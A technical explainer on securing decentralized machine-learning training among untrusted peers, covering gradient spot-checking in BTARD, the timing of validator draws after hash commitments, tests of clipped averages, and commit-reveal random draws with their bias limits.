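# Unpredictable validator assignment and collusion resistance in peer gradient checking

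## What gradient spot-checking protects, and against whom

Gradient spot-checking protects machine-learning runs that strangers carry out together over the internet from sabotage. Each participant, or peer, does a share of the computation and sends the result to the others. A random draw regularly assigns a few peers to redo someone else's share and report any mismatch. The checks cover only a small sample of the work, so a saboteur may well escape detection on a given day. The deterrent is the recurring risk of being caught and expelled by the group.

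*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) presents a full protocol of this kind, Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD), which needs no central server or trusted peer. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one who may misbehave in any way.

People do train models with strangers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter language model that peers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, with no list of approved participants. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller, 40-day run with 330 contributor machines, 669 joins and 607 departures. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, the largest models from three companies in this field used about 1,000 times less compute than centralized training, a comparison that excludes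 Covenant-72B.

In Covenant-72B, a validator program measures how much a peer's update improves the model on sample text, and gives the peer a negative score if the update helps more on random data than on its assigned data. In Agora, a central gatekeeper verifies each machine's software package before admitting it. Neither run relies on peers repeating each other's work. BTARD has the peers check each other, so a great deal depends on who checks whom.

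### Training by averaging

A model of this sort is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little to reduce the model's error. The gradient is a list of the same length that gives, for each parameter, the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error on a given batch of data. In data-parallel training, every peer holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own small random batch, called a minibatch. The peers then average their gradients and all apply the same average, which keeps the copies identical. Each gradient is a noisy estimate, and averaging many of them removes much of the noise.

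All-reduce procedures give every peer the average of all peers' gradients. BTARD builds on the butterfly form. With 16 peers and a model of 16 million parameters, each peer cuts its gradient into 16 slices of a million numbers. Peer 1 collects and averages everyone's first slice, peer 2 does the same with the second, and so on. Each peer then sends its averaged slice to all the others. Every peer sends 15 million numbers in each of these two phases, for a total of 30 million, slightly less than twice the length of the gradient. With a thousand peers, that total would rise only to about 32 million. A central server would receive 256 million numbers from the 16 peers at every step, and its load would grow with each added peer.

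Plain averaging offers no protection against a dishonest peer. Suppose 15 honest peers all send 0.2 for some parameter, and a sixteenth wants the average to be −0.2, which would push the parameter the wrong way. It sends −6.2, so the sum is −3.2 and the average is −0.2. The attacker can do this for every parameter at once.

There are n peers, of which b are attackers and h = n − b are honest, so the attackers' share is δ = b/n.

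### What clipping can and cannot do

The obvious repair is to replace the average with something that an outlier cannot drag around. BTARD uses CenteredClip, a rule from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a guess v at the true average, for instance the previous step's result, and corrects it:

v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖)

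Here gᵢ is the gradient from peer i. The rule subtracts the guess from each gradient, shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to length τ, and moves the guess by the average of the results. It can repeat these steps until the guess settles. A gradient a million times too large counts for no more than one at distance τ, and b attackers can shift the outcome by at most about τ·b/n. The rule is close to the ordinary mean when τ is large and close to a median when τ is small. When attackers are at most a tenth of the peers, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the expected squared error stays within a constant times δ times the spread of the honest gradients, though their constant is 4,000 and they did not try to tighten it.

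Clipping does not stop a patient attacker. Honest gradients vary because each comes from a different minibatch, and an attacker can hide a small push in this noise. Over thousands of steps the noise cancels, but a push that always points the same way adds up. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any rule that ignores what each peer sent in earlier rounds, there are problems on which an error of order δσ²/μ remains however long training runs, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. This lower bound applies to CenteredClip used alone, as it does to the median.

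Their own remedy was momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its past gradients, so that an honest worker's noise shrinks and an attacker's steady bias stands out. Gorbunov and colleagues chose instead to recompute gradients and ban workers caught cheating. If every attacked step carries some chance of a ban, each attacker can make only a limited number of attacks on average. Clipping limits the damage from each attack, so the expected total damage is bounded.

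The two remedies differ in how many steps attackers can add to training before the expected squared length of the gradient falls below ε². With clipping, momentum and a trusted server to aggregate gradients, attackers add a term of order δσ²/ε⁴. In BTARD they add one of order n²δσ²/(mε²), where m is the number of checks per step. Ignoring constants, BTARD's term is smaller when ε² is below m/n². Recomputation is therefore more useful when the run aims for high accuracy, and less useful when there are many peers and few checks.

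Random spot-checking also depends on clipping. In pipeline-parallel training, each machine holds only some layers of the model and passes its output to the next machine. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) rejects random sampling in this setting on the grounds that some attacks do their damage within a few iterations, and places trusted verifier nodes between the stages instead. There is no average over many peers to clip between stages, so a corrupted signal passes directly to the next machine. The objection is much weaker for data-parallel training with clipping, where one bad step does limited harm.

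### Repeating another peer's work

A gradient is the output of a fixed calculation, so anyone with the same model parameters, minibatch and code can repeat it. BTARD assumes a public dataset that every peer can read in full, and it picks each minibatch using a seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices in the sampling. The seed for a peer's next minibatch combines a random number shared by all peers with the peer's own number. The peer therefore cannot choose convenient data, and everyone else knows which examples it had to use.

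A validator is a peer whom the draw assigns to repeat another peer's calculation. The peer being checked is the target. In BTARD each validator checks one target and skips its own gradient for that step, so the run loses m gradients when it makes m checks. A match shows only that the target ran the agreed calculation. If someone has planted poisoned examples in the public dataset, an honest validator will reproduce the harmful gradient and approve it.

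Two honest peers can compute slightly different gradients from the same data, because different makes of graphics card may round differently or add numbers in a different order. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, allows honest runs to differ numerically across hardware as long as they follow the declared procedure. BTARD compares short fingerprints of the gradients, which match only if every digit of the gradients matches. Its language-model experiments ran on 16 cloud machines with the same type of card, but a crowd of volunteers would not have matching cards by chance. A checker can accept small differences instead, but an attacker can then alter the gradient within the tolerance without being detected.

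The scheme fails when training data are private. A hospital that trains on its own patients' records cannot share a minibatch with an outside validator, so the validator cannot recompute the gradient. Peers also cannot judge a gradient by its similarity to the others, because honest peers with different data should send different gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues restate a theorem of He, Karimireddy and Jaggi that if honest peers' gradients typically differ from their average by ζ, every training method has cases in which its error stays at order δζ²/μ or above, even with a trusted server. Attackers can shift their gradients by about ζ and pass for honest peers with unusual data.

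Trusted hardware can check gradients without any other peer having to see the data, though everyone has to trust the hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to tamper with. The environment recomputes gradients on a small random subset of steps and stops the training if the discrepancy exceeds a tolerance.

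### The attackers

BTARD's threat model assumes strong attackers. They can send anything or refuse to send, and they can coordinate perfectly. They know everything, including every honest peer's gradient, except honest peers' private keys and the random values those peers have generated but not yet revealed. Besides sending false gradients, attackers can return a wrong average for a slice, falsely accuse an honest peer, or, when serving as validator, approve a target without checking it.

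Gorbunov and colleagues assume that the set of attackers stays the same throughout the run and makes up less than half of the peers (δ < 1/2). Theorems on the variant of BTARD with additional gradient clipping require a stricter limit, b ≤ 0.15(n − m), which allows two attackers for 16 peers and one check per step. When Gorbunov and colleagues ran that variant with seven attackers among 16 peers, training recovered. This result is encouraging, but those proofs don't cover that many attackers.

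A standard cryptographic tool, the hash function, helps protect the honest peers. It turns data of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, even a slight change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly find another input that gives the same hash. A peer that publishes the hash of its gradient therefore commits to that gradient without revealing it, since a gradient substituted later would not match. Validators also compare these hashes. In a checked step, peers commit before they learn whom the draw has selected.

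Digital signatures let peers verify who sent each message. Each peer keeps a private key secret and announces a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the peer's signature on a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. An attacker therefore cannot forge an honest peer's messages or alter them in transit.

A broadcast channel ensures that once one honest peer has received a message, all honest peers eventually receive it. If an attacker sends one hash to half of the group and a different hash to the other half, both hashes therefore reach every honest peer. Both carry the attacker's signature, so every honest peer bans the attacker on the same evidence, without a vote. Gorbunov and colleagues use GossipSub, in which each peer relays a message to a fixed number of neighbours. In a round where everyone broadcasts, each peer's traffic grows in proportion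 to the number of peers, n, rather than with n², as it would if everyone relayed every message to everyone. The channel carries only short items such as hashes, while peers send gradients directly to each other.

### What the assignment must withstand

Gradient spot-checking doesn't help if attackers can arrange for the checks to miss them. The draw that matches validators with targets therefore has to meet three separate requirements.

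Attackers must not be able to predict who will check whom, or when. Suppose the peers check each other on a fixed schedule, and everyone knows that peer 7 will be checked at step 40. Peer 7 sends poisoned gradients at steps 1 to 39, behaves at step 40 and resumes the attack at step 41. Even an honest validator with a flawless check finds nothing. Knowing the validator's identity in advance is similarly harmful, because a peer that knows an accomplice will check it at the next step can attack then without risk.

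Attackers must also be unable to influence the draw, and unpredictability alone doesn't ensure this. If one peer makes the draw on its own computer and announces the result, nobody can predict the outcome, not even that peer. But if that peer is one of the attackers, it can keep redrawing in private until no honest validator is assigned to an accomplice, then announce that draw as if it were the first.

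Spot-checking also requires that attackers not hold too many of the validator slots. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that when one attacker has to validate another, it can report a successful check without doing the work, and neither is penalized. Suppose seven of 16 peers are attackers and nobody can predict or influence the draw. A checked attacker's validator is one of the other 15 peers, six of whom are accomplices, so if all 15 are equally likely, 40% of the checks on attackers are worthless. Better randomness cannot lower that figure, because it depends on the attackers' share of the eligible validators. That share is hard to limit in an open run, where one attacker can join under many names (a Sybil attack).

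## The order of steps in one checked training round

In BTARD, all peers record their work before anyone knows whose work the validators will check. A round with 16 peers and one validator runs as follows.

1. Each peer computes a gradient on the minibatch that its seed determines.
2. It cuts the gradient into 16 slices and broadcasts a hash of every slice.
3. Once everyone's hashes have arrived, it sends each slice to the peer responsible for averaging it. The recipient hashes the slice and compares the result with the hash from step 2.
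4. Each peer computes the clipped average of the 16 versions of its slice and broadcasts a hash of the average. It then sends the average itself to the others, who compare it with the hash.
5. The peers jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict.
6. From this number, every peer derives the same validator, the same target, a random direction for testing the averages, and the seeds for the next minibatches.
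7. The peers test the averages and update their copies of the model.
8. The validator recomputes the target's gradient from the old parameters, while the other peers work on the next round.

The validator cuts the recomputed gradient into the same 16 slices and compares their hashes with those the target broadcast. If any hash differs, the validator accuses the target, which is then banned. By then the peers have already applied the averaged gradient, and BTARD has no step for undoing it. A poisoned gradient therefore damages the model once, to an extent limited by clipping, before the ban stops the target from sending another.

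Covenant-72B reverses this order. Its validator program, which Lidin and colleagues describe, scores submissions first and then selects the ones that enter the round's average. It runs its main test on only some of the peers each round, and keeps a running ranking so that a peer's standing doesn't depend on one noisy score. Scoring first can keep a bad update out of the average, but the peers have to trust whoever runs the validator.

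### What each hash fixes

Without hashes, a poisoner drawn as the target could claim to have sent the correct gradient. Each of the other peers has seen only one slice, and accomplices among them would support the claim. The signed hashes from step 2 prevent this. If the poisoner hashed the correct gradient but sent poisoned slices, an honest recipient would notice the mismatch in step 3. Only an accomplice would accept such a slice, which could then affect the model only through the average that the accomplice sends out. Peers hash each slice separately because a recipient with one slice could not check a hash of the whole gradient.

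These hashes do not have to keep anything secret, since any peer could recompute an honest peer's gradient anyway.

The hashes in step 4 commit each averaging peer to one average. Without them, a malicious peer could send different averages to different peers, and their copies of the model would diverge. It could also wait to send its average until it knew the test direction, and then choose a false average that passes the test.

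The seeds come from the previous round's draw so that an attacker can't choose its own. If it could, it might try thousands of minibatches and submit the most harmful gradient it found, which a validator would approve because it was computed correctly.

### Why the draw comes after the hashes

A check catches a poisoner when two things happen in the same round: the poisoner has committed to a false gradient, and the draw assigns it an honest validator. Let p be the probability of such an assignment. If the poisoner commits first and the draw does not depend on what it committed to, then

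Pr(caught | it cheats) = Pr(honest validator assigned | it cheats) = p,

however cleverly it chose the round. If the poisoner sees the draw first, it sends a correct gradient whenever it has an honest validator and a false one in all other rounds. The two events then never coincide, and the probability is zero.

Suppose seven of the 16 peers are attackers. A particular attacker is the target in one round out of 16 on average, and nine of its 15 possible validators are honest, so the chance that an honest validator checks it in a given round is p = 1/16 × 9/15 = 3.75%. If the peers make the draw before step 2, each attacker can cheat without risk in the other 96.25% of rounds, even if the draw is perfectly random and free of manipulation. Each round's single check can catch at most one attacker, so at least six of the seven can cheat in every round.

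A known rotation has the same weakness. With one check per round, the peers could work through all 240 pairings of a target with a validator (16 × 15) in a published order. Each attacker is then the target in 15 of the 240 rounds, nine times with an honest validator and six times with an accomplice. It behaves in those nine rounds and cheats in the other 231. (These figures ignore the few gradients that each peer skips while serving as validator.)

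| Assignment of one check per round | Rounds in which an attacker can cheat without risk | Chance of catching a careful attacker each time it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Known rotation | 231 of 240 | 0 |
| Random draw before the hashes | 231 of 240 on average | 0 |
| Random draw after the hashes | none | 3.75% |

All three arrangements take the same amount of work and assign each attacker an honest validator nine times in 240 rounds, either exactly or on average. But with the late draw, an attacker that cheats in 231 rounds has a 0.9625²³¹ chance, or about 1 in 7,000, of escaping detection every time.

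Because validators are drawn late, attackers can choose only how often to cheat. Gorbunov and colleagues tested a slower attack on image classification, with seven of 16 peers sending false gradients only every tenth step. The attacks lasted about ten times longer but disturbed training less at their peak, and one validator per step was enough for the model to recover.

Honest peers must also keep the result of the draw hidden until every peer has broadcast its gradient hash, or until they have excluded the peers that missed the deadline. If they reveal it after only 15 of 16 peers have broadcast their hashes, the last peer can look up its validator before deciding which gradient to hash.

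### The same rule in other schemes

Schemes for auditing a single trainer follow the same order but with different timing. *Training Witnesses* (2026) records fingerprints of the model and the data before an update, then a fingerprint of the result, and only then decides at random whether to challenge that update. In *OVIG*, the trainer commits to evidence for the whole run, and the stretches to replay are chosen at random at the end. Waiting until the end suits a customer who has paid for a finished model and can wait. BTARD's peers apply each average immediately, so they need a new random draw every round.

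*PoCQ* (2026) describes a scheme that appears to follow the rule but may break it. The scheme is for federated learning, in which participants train on their own data, and it keeps its records in a chain of blocks, each of which includes the hash of the block before. The algorithm assigns auditors after closing the list of commitments, but it computes the assignment from the previous block's hash. If that block dates from the preceding round, as the notation suggests, every participant can work out its auditors before committing to anything. Assigning auditors after commitments close prevents this only if the assignment depends on something an attacker couldn't have known earlier.

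*SEDULity* (2025) chooses the group of verifiers early, so that they have time to download the training data. After the trainer uploads evidence for all stages of its work, each verifier picks some stages at random to repeat. A trainer that learns who is in the group can try to recruit them, but it still can't predict which stages an honest verifier will pick. Several verifiers examine each task, and one who finds a bad stage alerts the rest, who repeat it. Knowing the group is therefore of limited use to a trainer that controls only a few of its members. It is more useful in BTARD, where each target has only one validator.

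Even a draw made after the trainer commits can reveal too much about later draws. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) splits a training run into short segments and has a verifier repeat k of them. The trainer commits to its segments at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), and randomness that becomes available afterwards decides which of them to check. If k is fixed in advance, a trainer that has seen all k draws knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it. With ten draws spread uniformly at random over the run, about the last eleventh goes unchecked on average. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones.

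BTARD has no such fixed total, because each round draws afresh from all the remaining peers. A fairness rule could bring the problem back. Suppose the peers agree that the draw should pick everyone as target exactly once in every 16 rounds, in a random order revealed one round at a time. An attacker could then behave honestly until its turn has passed and cheat for the rest of the cycle. On average, 7.5 rounds remain after its turn, so it can cheat in 47% of all rounds at no risk.

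### Testing the averages

Recomputing gradients does not directly show whether the peers averaged them correctly. An attacker may send a correct gradient but return a false average for its assigned slice. The other peers can't repeat the averaging without collecting every peer's slices, the load that the butterfly arrangement is designed to avoid.

BTARD instead uses a property of the correct answer. When the clipping rule has settled on an average ĝ[j] for slice j, the clipped differences between the peers' slices and that average cancel out:

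Σᵢ Δᵢʲ = 0, where Δᵢʲ = (gᵢ[j] − ĝ[j]) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ[j] − ĝ[j]‖)

Each peer i knows its own slice gᵢ[j] and has received ĝ[j], so it can compute its difference Δᵢʲ. Broadcasting the whole difference would use too much bandwidth. The draw therefore supplies a random direction z[j], a list of numbers as long as the slice, and each peer broadcasts a single number, the inner product sᵢʲ = ⟨z[j], Δᵢʲ⟩, which it computes by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the differences add up to zero, so do the inner products. If they don't, the inner products add up to zero only when the leftover error is at right angles to z[j], which has probability zero for a random direction.

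In an example with three peers, the slices are (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), and the clipping radius is large enough that nothing is clipped. The correct average is (2, 2). With z = (0.6, 0.8), the peers broadcast the inner products −2.2, 0.6 and 1.6, which add up to zero. If the averaging peer returns (3, 2) instead, the inner products become −2.8, 0 and 1.0. These add up to −1.8, so everyone can see that something is wrong.

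If the averaging peer knows z before it commits to an average, it can return (6, −1). This is far from the true average, but its error, (4, −3), is at right angles to z, so the three inner products are −2.2, 0.6 and 1.6, as in the honest case. For a slice of a million numbers, the test imposes one equation on a million unknowns, which leaves the attacker free to choose all but one of them. The direction z must therefore be drawn after the hashes of the averages, for the same reason that the target must be chosen after the hashes of the gradients.

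The sum is rarely exactly zero, because computers round and the clipping rule stops after a finite number of repetitions. Gorbunov and colleagues assume an exact solution in their proof, but a working system has to accept small deviations. The size of this tolerance matters a great deal because, for a slice of a million numbers, the inner product of the error with a random direction of length 1 is typically about a thousandth of the error's length. An error several hundred times larger than the tolerance could therefore often pass.

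The test also relies on peers to report their own inner products correctly. In the example with the false average (3, 2), the third peer could broadcast 2.8 instead of 1.0, which would make the sum zero again. The averaging peer holds the third peer's slice and can detect the false value, but won't report it if the two are colluding. The other peers have only a hash of the slice, from which they can't compute an inner product. The false value is then detected only if an honest validator recomputes the third peer's gradient and the true inner product. An attacker can be sure of passing such a check only by broadcasting the true value. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that if all attackers do so, only the correct average passes the test.

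BTARD also limits large errors. If more than half of the peers find that an average is more than a set distance from their own slices, all peers average that slice again. Catching smaller errors still depends on the validators.

In the proof, the random choice of validators comes after the averaging and its tests. The simplified version of the algorithm instead uses a single draw for both the test direction and the validators. Peers can't compute their inner products until they know the direction, and by then they also know who will check whom. The attackers can therefore have an accomplice without an honest validator report the false inner product. With one check per round and two or more attackers, such an accomplice is always available, so a false average below the distance limit carries no risk. The peers can prevent this by choosing validators in a second draw, after they have broadcast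 the inner products. They can also use the next round's draw to choose the current round's validators, which needs no extra draw but delays each check by a round and makes peers keep old parameters for longer.

### What a round costs

Each peer sends and receives on the order of d + n² numbers per round. The d term comes from the gradient slices and averages, which peers would exchange even without any protection. The n² term comes from the broadcasts, since every peer receives the n slice hashes and n inner products that each of the n peers announces.

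Assuming 32 bytes per hash and 4 bytes per number, the hashes and test values for the 16-million-parameter model with 16 peers come to about 11 kilobytes per peer, compared with 120 megabytes of slices and averages. With a thousand peers, they would come to about 40 megabytes, compared with 128 megabytes. Relaying the broadcasts adds more copies in both cases. The security traffic does not depend on the size of the model, so it is negligible for large models but noticeable when many peers train a small one.

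Waiting can take longer than sending data, because every peer has to wait for the slowest one at a synchronization point, and home internet connections can be slow. In a naive version of BTARD, peers would wait before averaging, for the test direction, and for the choice of validators. Gorbunov and colleagues reduce this to two synchronization points per round by using one draw for both the test direction and the validators, which also creates the gap in the test. Peers wait once before they exchange slices and once in a background task that runs the draw and the checks while they compute their next gradients. Accusations occasionally add another pause.

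Peers can't run the draw in the background if it also supplies the next seeds, because a peer needs its seed before it can start on a minibatch. The formal version of the algorithm treats the seeds as given in advance, and peers could also take them from an earlier round's draw. Releasing seeds early does not weaken the checks, because an attacker learns which examples it will process but not whether anyone will repeat the calculation. With a background draw, a validator may also learn of its assignment halfway through computing its next gradient, and it then has to abandon that gradient or do the check a round later.

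Checking reduces training throughput mainly because validators contribute no gradients while they check. With one validator among 16 peers, the run loses a sixteenth of its gradient computation, and with two it loses an eighth. The other steps add little time. When Gorbunov and colleagues trained the language model ALBERT-large on 16 machines, an average step took 28.6 seconds. Generating the random direction took 0.03 seconds, and the clipped averaging took between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the number of repetitions.

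## Drawing a random number among peers who do not trust each other

Once every peer has broadcast its gradient hashes, the group needs a random number to pick the validator and the target. No single peer can supply it, because the others cannot tell whether that peer is an attacker. *SoK*, a survey by Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, evaluates protocols for joint random draws on whether anyone can predict the result or bias it (steer it towards an outcome they prefer). BTARD uses a multi-party random number generator (MPRNG), whose result is unpredictable as long as at least one peer is honest. Attackers can still bias the result by stopping their messages at the right moment.

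### Commit, then reveal

The simplest method is for every peer to broadcast random bits and for everyone to combine them with XOR ("exclusive or", written ⊕). XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping* points out that the last peer to broadcast then controls the output completely. For example, if three of four peers have broadcast 1011, 0110 and 1100, which combine to 0001, the fourth can make the result 0111 by sending 0110.

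A commit-reveal procedure prevents this by making every peer fix its string before it sees anyone else's. Gorbunov and colleagues describe the following steps.

1. Each peer i generates a random string xᵢ of k bits and a long second random string sᵢ, known as a salt.
2. It broadcasts the commitment hᵢ = hash(i‖xᵢ‖sᵢ), where i is the peer's identifier and ‖ means joining strings end to end.
3. The peers wait until everyone's commitment has arrived.
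4. Each peer reveals xᵢ and sᵢ.
5. Each peer hashes the values that the others revealed and compares the results with their commitments.
6. If a peer has revealed nothing, or values that do not match its commitment, the others stop trusting it and repeat the draw.
7. If everything matches, all peers compute the result x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ.

In the four-peer example, suppose peer 4 has committed to 1110. The result is 0001 ⊕ 1110 = 1111. The peers might agree that the first two bits identify the target (00 for peer 1, up to 11 for peer 4) and that the last two give the number of places from the target to the validator, wrapping around from peer 4 to peer 1. With 1111, peer 4 is the target and peer 3 is its validator. If the last two bits were 00, the target would have to check itself, so everyone would hash the result to get new bits. A real draw uses a much longer string.

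One honest peer is enough to make the result uniform, meaning that every string is equally likely. Suppose that only peer 2 is honest. The other three strings combine to a = 1001, so the result is x₂ ⊕ 1001. As x₂ runs through all 16 possible strings, the result also takes each of the 16 values exactly once. For any particular result r,

Pr(x = r) = Pr(x₂ = r ⊕ a) = 1/2ᵏ,

which is 1/16 here. The argument requires that a does not depend on x₂. The commitments ensure this, because the attackers had seen only a hash of x₂ when they fixed their own strings. The argument also requires everyone to reveal.

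The identifier in the hash prevents attackers from passing off another peer's commitment as their own. Without it, peer 4 could broadcast a copy of peer 2's hash, wait for peer 2 to reveal x₂ and s₂, and repeat them. The two equal strings would cancel, leaving x₁ ⊕ x₃. If peers 1 and 3 were accomplices, they would have known this result from the start. With the identifier, the attack fails in step 5, because the others hash peer 4's revealed values with the number 4, and the result doesn't match the hash peer 2 made with the number 2. The signed messages should also carry the round number. Otherwise an attacker could rebroadcast an honest peer's old commitment in a new round, and that peer could be banned for appearing to have sent two contradictory hashes.

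The salt prevents guessing. A hash hides its input only if there are too many possible inputs to try. Without it, an attacker could hash all 16 possible four-bit strings and see which one matched peer 2's commitment. After such a dictionary attack on every honest peer, the attacker could choose its own string to produce any result it liked. A random 256-bit string is already impossible to guess, but a draw among the 240 pairings of 16 peers might use strings as short as eight bits, which only the salt would keep secret.

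The draw uses little bandwidth. Each peer broadcasts three 32-byte values, so a draw among 16 peers takes about 1.5 kilobytes per peer before relaying. Peers can send their commitments together with their gradient hashes, since a commitment hides the value it commits to. Only the reveals have to wait until all the gradient hashes are in.

### Blum's coin toss

The procedure descends from a two-person protocol. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the telephone to decide who gets the car. Alice commits to a secret, Bob guesses one of its properties, and Alice reveals the secret to show whether he was right. (Gorbunov and colleagues cite the 1983 printing.)

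Blum's commitment used number theory instead of a hash. Bob publishes N, the product of two large secret primes, each leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Alice picks a random x and sends Bob the remainder of x² after division by N. That remainder has four square roots of two kinds, and anyone who sees a root can quickly calculate its kind. Bob sees only the square, so he can only guess which kind of root Alice holds.

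With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and x = 2, Alice sends 4. The roots 2 and 75 are of one kind, and 9 and 68 are of the other. If Bob guesses correctly, Alice can deny it only by producing 9 or 68. But anyone who knows both 2 and 9 can factor N, because their difference, 7, divides 77. Blum proposed a 160-digit N, which he assumed Alice could not factor.

Gorbunov and colleagues call it trivial to extend the protocol from one bit and two people to many bits and many peers, provided that the peers have a broadcast channel. Blum noted in a footnote that Alice could dislike the result and claim that Bob never sent his guess, and the extended protocol has the same weakness. He proposed that a judge examine the signed messages and force both parties to complete the protocol. Peers who train a model over the internet have no judge who can force an unresponsive machine to answer.

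### The last revealer

In step 4, an attacker can wait until every honest string has arrived before revealing its own. It cannot change its string, but it learns the result before the honest peers do and can keep the result from them by not revealing its string.

What a peer gains by withholding its string depends on how the group handles the omission. Suppose the group combines the remaining strings. In the four-peer example, peer 4 sees that revealing 1110 would produce 1111 and make peer 4 the target. If it stays silent, the result is 0001, and peer 2 checks peer 1 instead.

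Several colluders have more choice. If c attackers wait until all the honest strings are known, each can either reveal its string or stay silent, so together they can choose among 2ᶜ results. With 16 peers, seven of them attackers who all cheat, and one check per step, 7 × 9 = 63 of the 240 equally likely pairings give an attacker an honest validator. A fair draw therefore catches an attacker with probability 63/240 = 0.2625. Attackers who can choose the result are caught only if all 2ᶜ results would expose one of them. If the results are treated as independent, the probability of this is 0.2625 raised to the power 2ᶜ.

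| Attackers who hold back | Results they can choose from | Chance of a catch per round | Average number of rounds to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.26 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.005 | 211 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.00002 | 44,000 |

If all seven attackers are willing to withhold their strings, they can choose from 128 results and would practically never be caught. Drawing without the missing strings therefore makes the checks almost worthless. Repeating the draw without a penalty is no better, because a single attacker can force repeats until the result suits the group.

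Randomizing the order of the reveals helps to some extent. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) does this with a second layer of commitments. An attacker whose turn comes before the last honest peer's must decide whether to reveal without knowing the result, so only attackers who come later can gain by withholding. If the order is fair and the group leaves out missing strings, the chance of a catch in the 16-peer example is about 0.17, which is far better than 0.00002 but still well below 0.26. The peers also have to reveal one after another instead of all at once.

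Lottery designers face the same problem. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira et al., 2026) still uses commit-reveal and combines the players' secrets with a value that a blockchain produces later.

### Cleve's limit and the value of an honest majority

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no protocol with a limited number of rounds can completely remove the bias from a common random bit if half of the participants may be attackers.

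His proof starts with two parties. At any point, each has a fallback answer to give if the other stops cooperating. These answers are independent before the first message and should agree after the last, so at some point one party must have learned something about the outcome that the other has not. If it dislikes what it has learned, it can quit before sending its next message.

For a protocol with r rounds in which two parties agree on the output with probability at least 1/2 + ε, Cleve lists 4r + 1 simple quitting strategies and shows that at least one shifts the honest party's probability of outputting 0 or 1 by ε/(4r + 1) or more. If the parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the shift is at least 1/(8r + 2), which for ten rounds is 1/82, or a little over one percentage point. The result extends to larger groups by treating each half of the group as one party, though the guaranteed shift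 becomes smaller.

More rounds can reduce the bias, but slowly. Cleve describes a two-party protocol that tosses r coins and takes the majority outcome. A party that quits can spoil only one toss, because the honest party replaces the remaining tosses with its own random bits. One toss rarely decides the majority, so the bias is of order 1/√r. By this estimate, reducing the bias to about 1% would take roughly 10,000 tosses. Beimel, Omri and Orlov report in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that for more than two decades the best known protocols for larger groups had a bias of t/√r, where t is the number of attackers. BTARD needs a new draw every round of training, so exchanging thousands of messages for each draw would be impractical.

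Cleve notes that earlier protocols achieve a negligible bias when more than half of the participants are honest, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A common method is verifiable secret sharing. Each peer splits its random string into pieces and sends one piece to every peer, along with evidence that the pieces are consistent. With 16 peers, it can split the string so that any nine pieces can reconstruct it and eight reveal nothing. Seven attackers then hold too few pieces to read an honest string early. If one of them refuses to reveal its own string, the nine honest peers can combine their pieces to recover it, so the refusal does not change the result.

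With secret sharing, the traffic per peer typically grows with n² instead of n. If the attackers hold nine of the 16 places, they can also reconstruct every honest string before committing to their own, and so choose the result. Commit-reveal would still give an unpredictable, though biased, number in that case. *Game Theoretically Fair Leader Election in O(log log n) Rounds* argues that an honest majority is not a reasonable assumption in open systems where participants can easily make up pseudonyms. But BTARD already assumes such a majority for other reasons, so secret sharing would be a natural choice for small groups that need an unbiased draw.

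### Banning whoever aborts

BTARD uses a simpler remedy, in which the group bans every peer that aborts the draw and starts again without it. Gorbunov and colleagues write that this eliminates the bias problem, but the draw can still be biased.

Suppose five peers toss a coin and two of them are attackers who want heads. If the first toss comes up tails, one attacker withholds its string and accepts a ban. If the second toss also comes up tails, the other attacker does the same. The coin therefore comes up heads with probability 7/8 instead of 1/2. The ban limits this bias because each abort removes one attacker, so seven attackers can force at most seven redraws in the entire run.

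Similar schemes for lotteries require a deposit, which participants forfeit if they refuse to reveal. *PureLottery* (2024) points out that the deposit has to be as high as the prize to make refusal unprofitable. In BTARD, the banned identity corresponds to the deposit, and the identities saved by the abort correspond to the prize.

With one check per step, aborting to cover up a false gradient doesn't reduce the number of identities the attackers lose. If the draw goes ahead, it exposes one attacker. If an attacker aborts, the group bans that attacker and draws again among the remaining 15 peers, six of whom are attackers. If all the attackers cheated in that round, the new draw exposes another with probability (6 × 9)/(15 × 14) = 0.26, so they lose 1.26 identities on average instead of one.

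With two checks per step, attackers can lose fewer identities by aborting a draw. BTARD's formal algorithm draws four different peers, two as targets and two as validators. With 7 attackers and 9 honest peers, there are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 possible draws, and 7 × 6 × 9 × 8 = 3,024 of them assign two honest validators to two attackers. Two attackers are therefore caught at once with probability 0.069. If they let the draw stand, they lose two identities. If one aborts, they lose that identity and another 2 × 0.257 = 0.51 on average in the redraw, for a total of 1.51. If they also abort whenever a redraw catches two more, the total falls to about 1.48.

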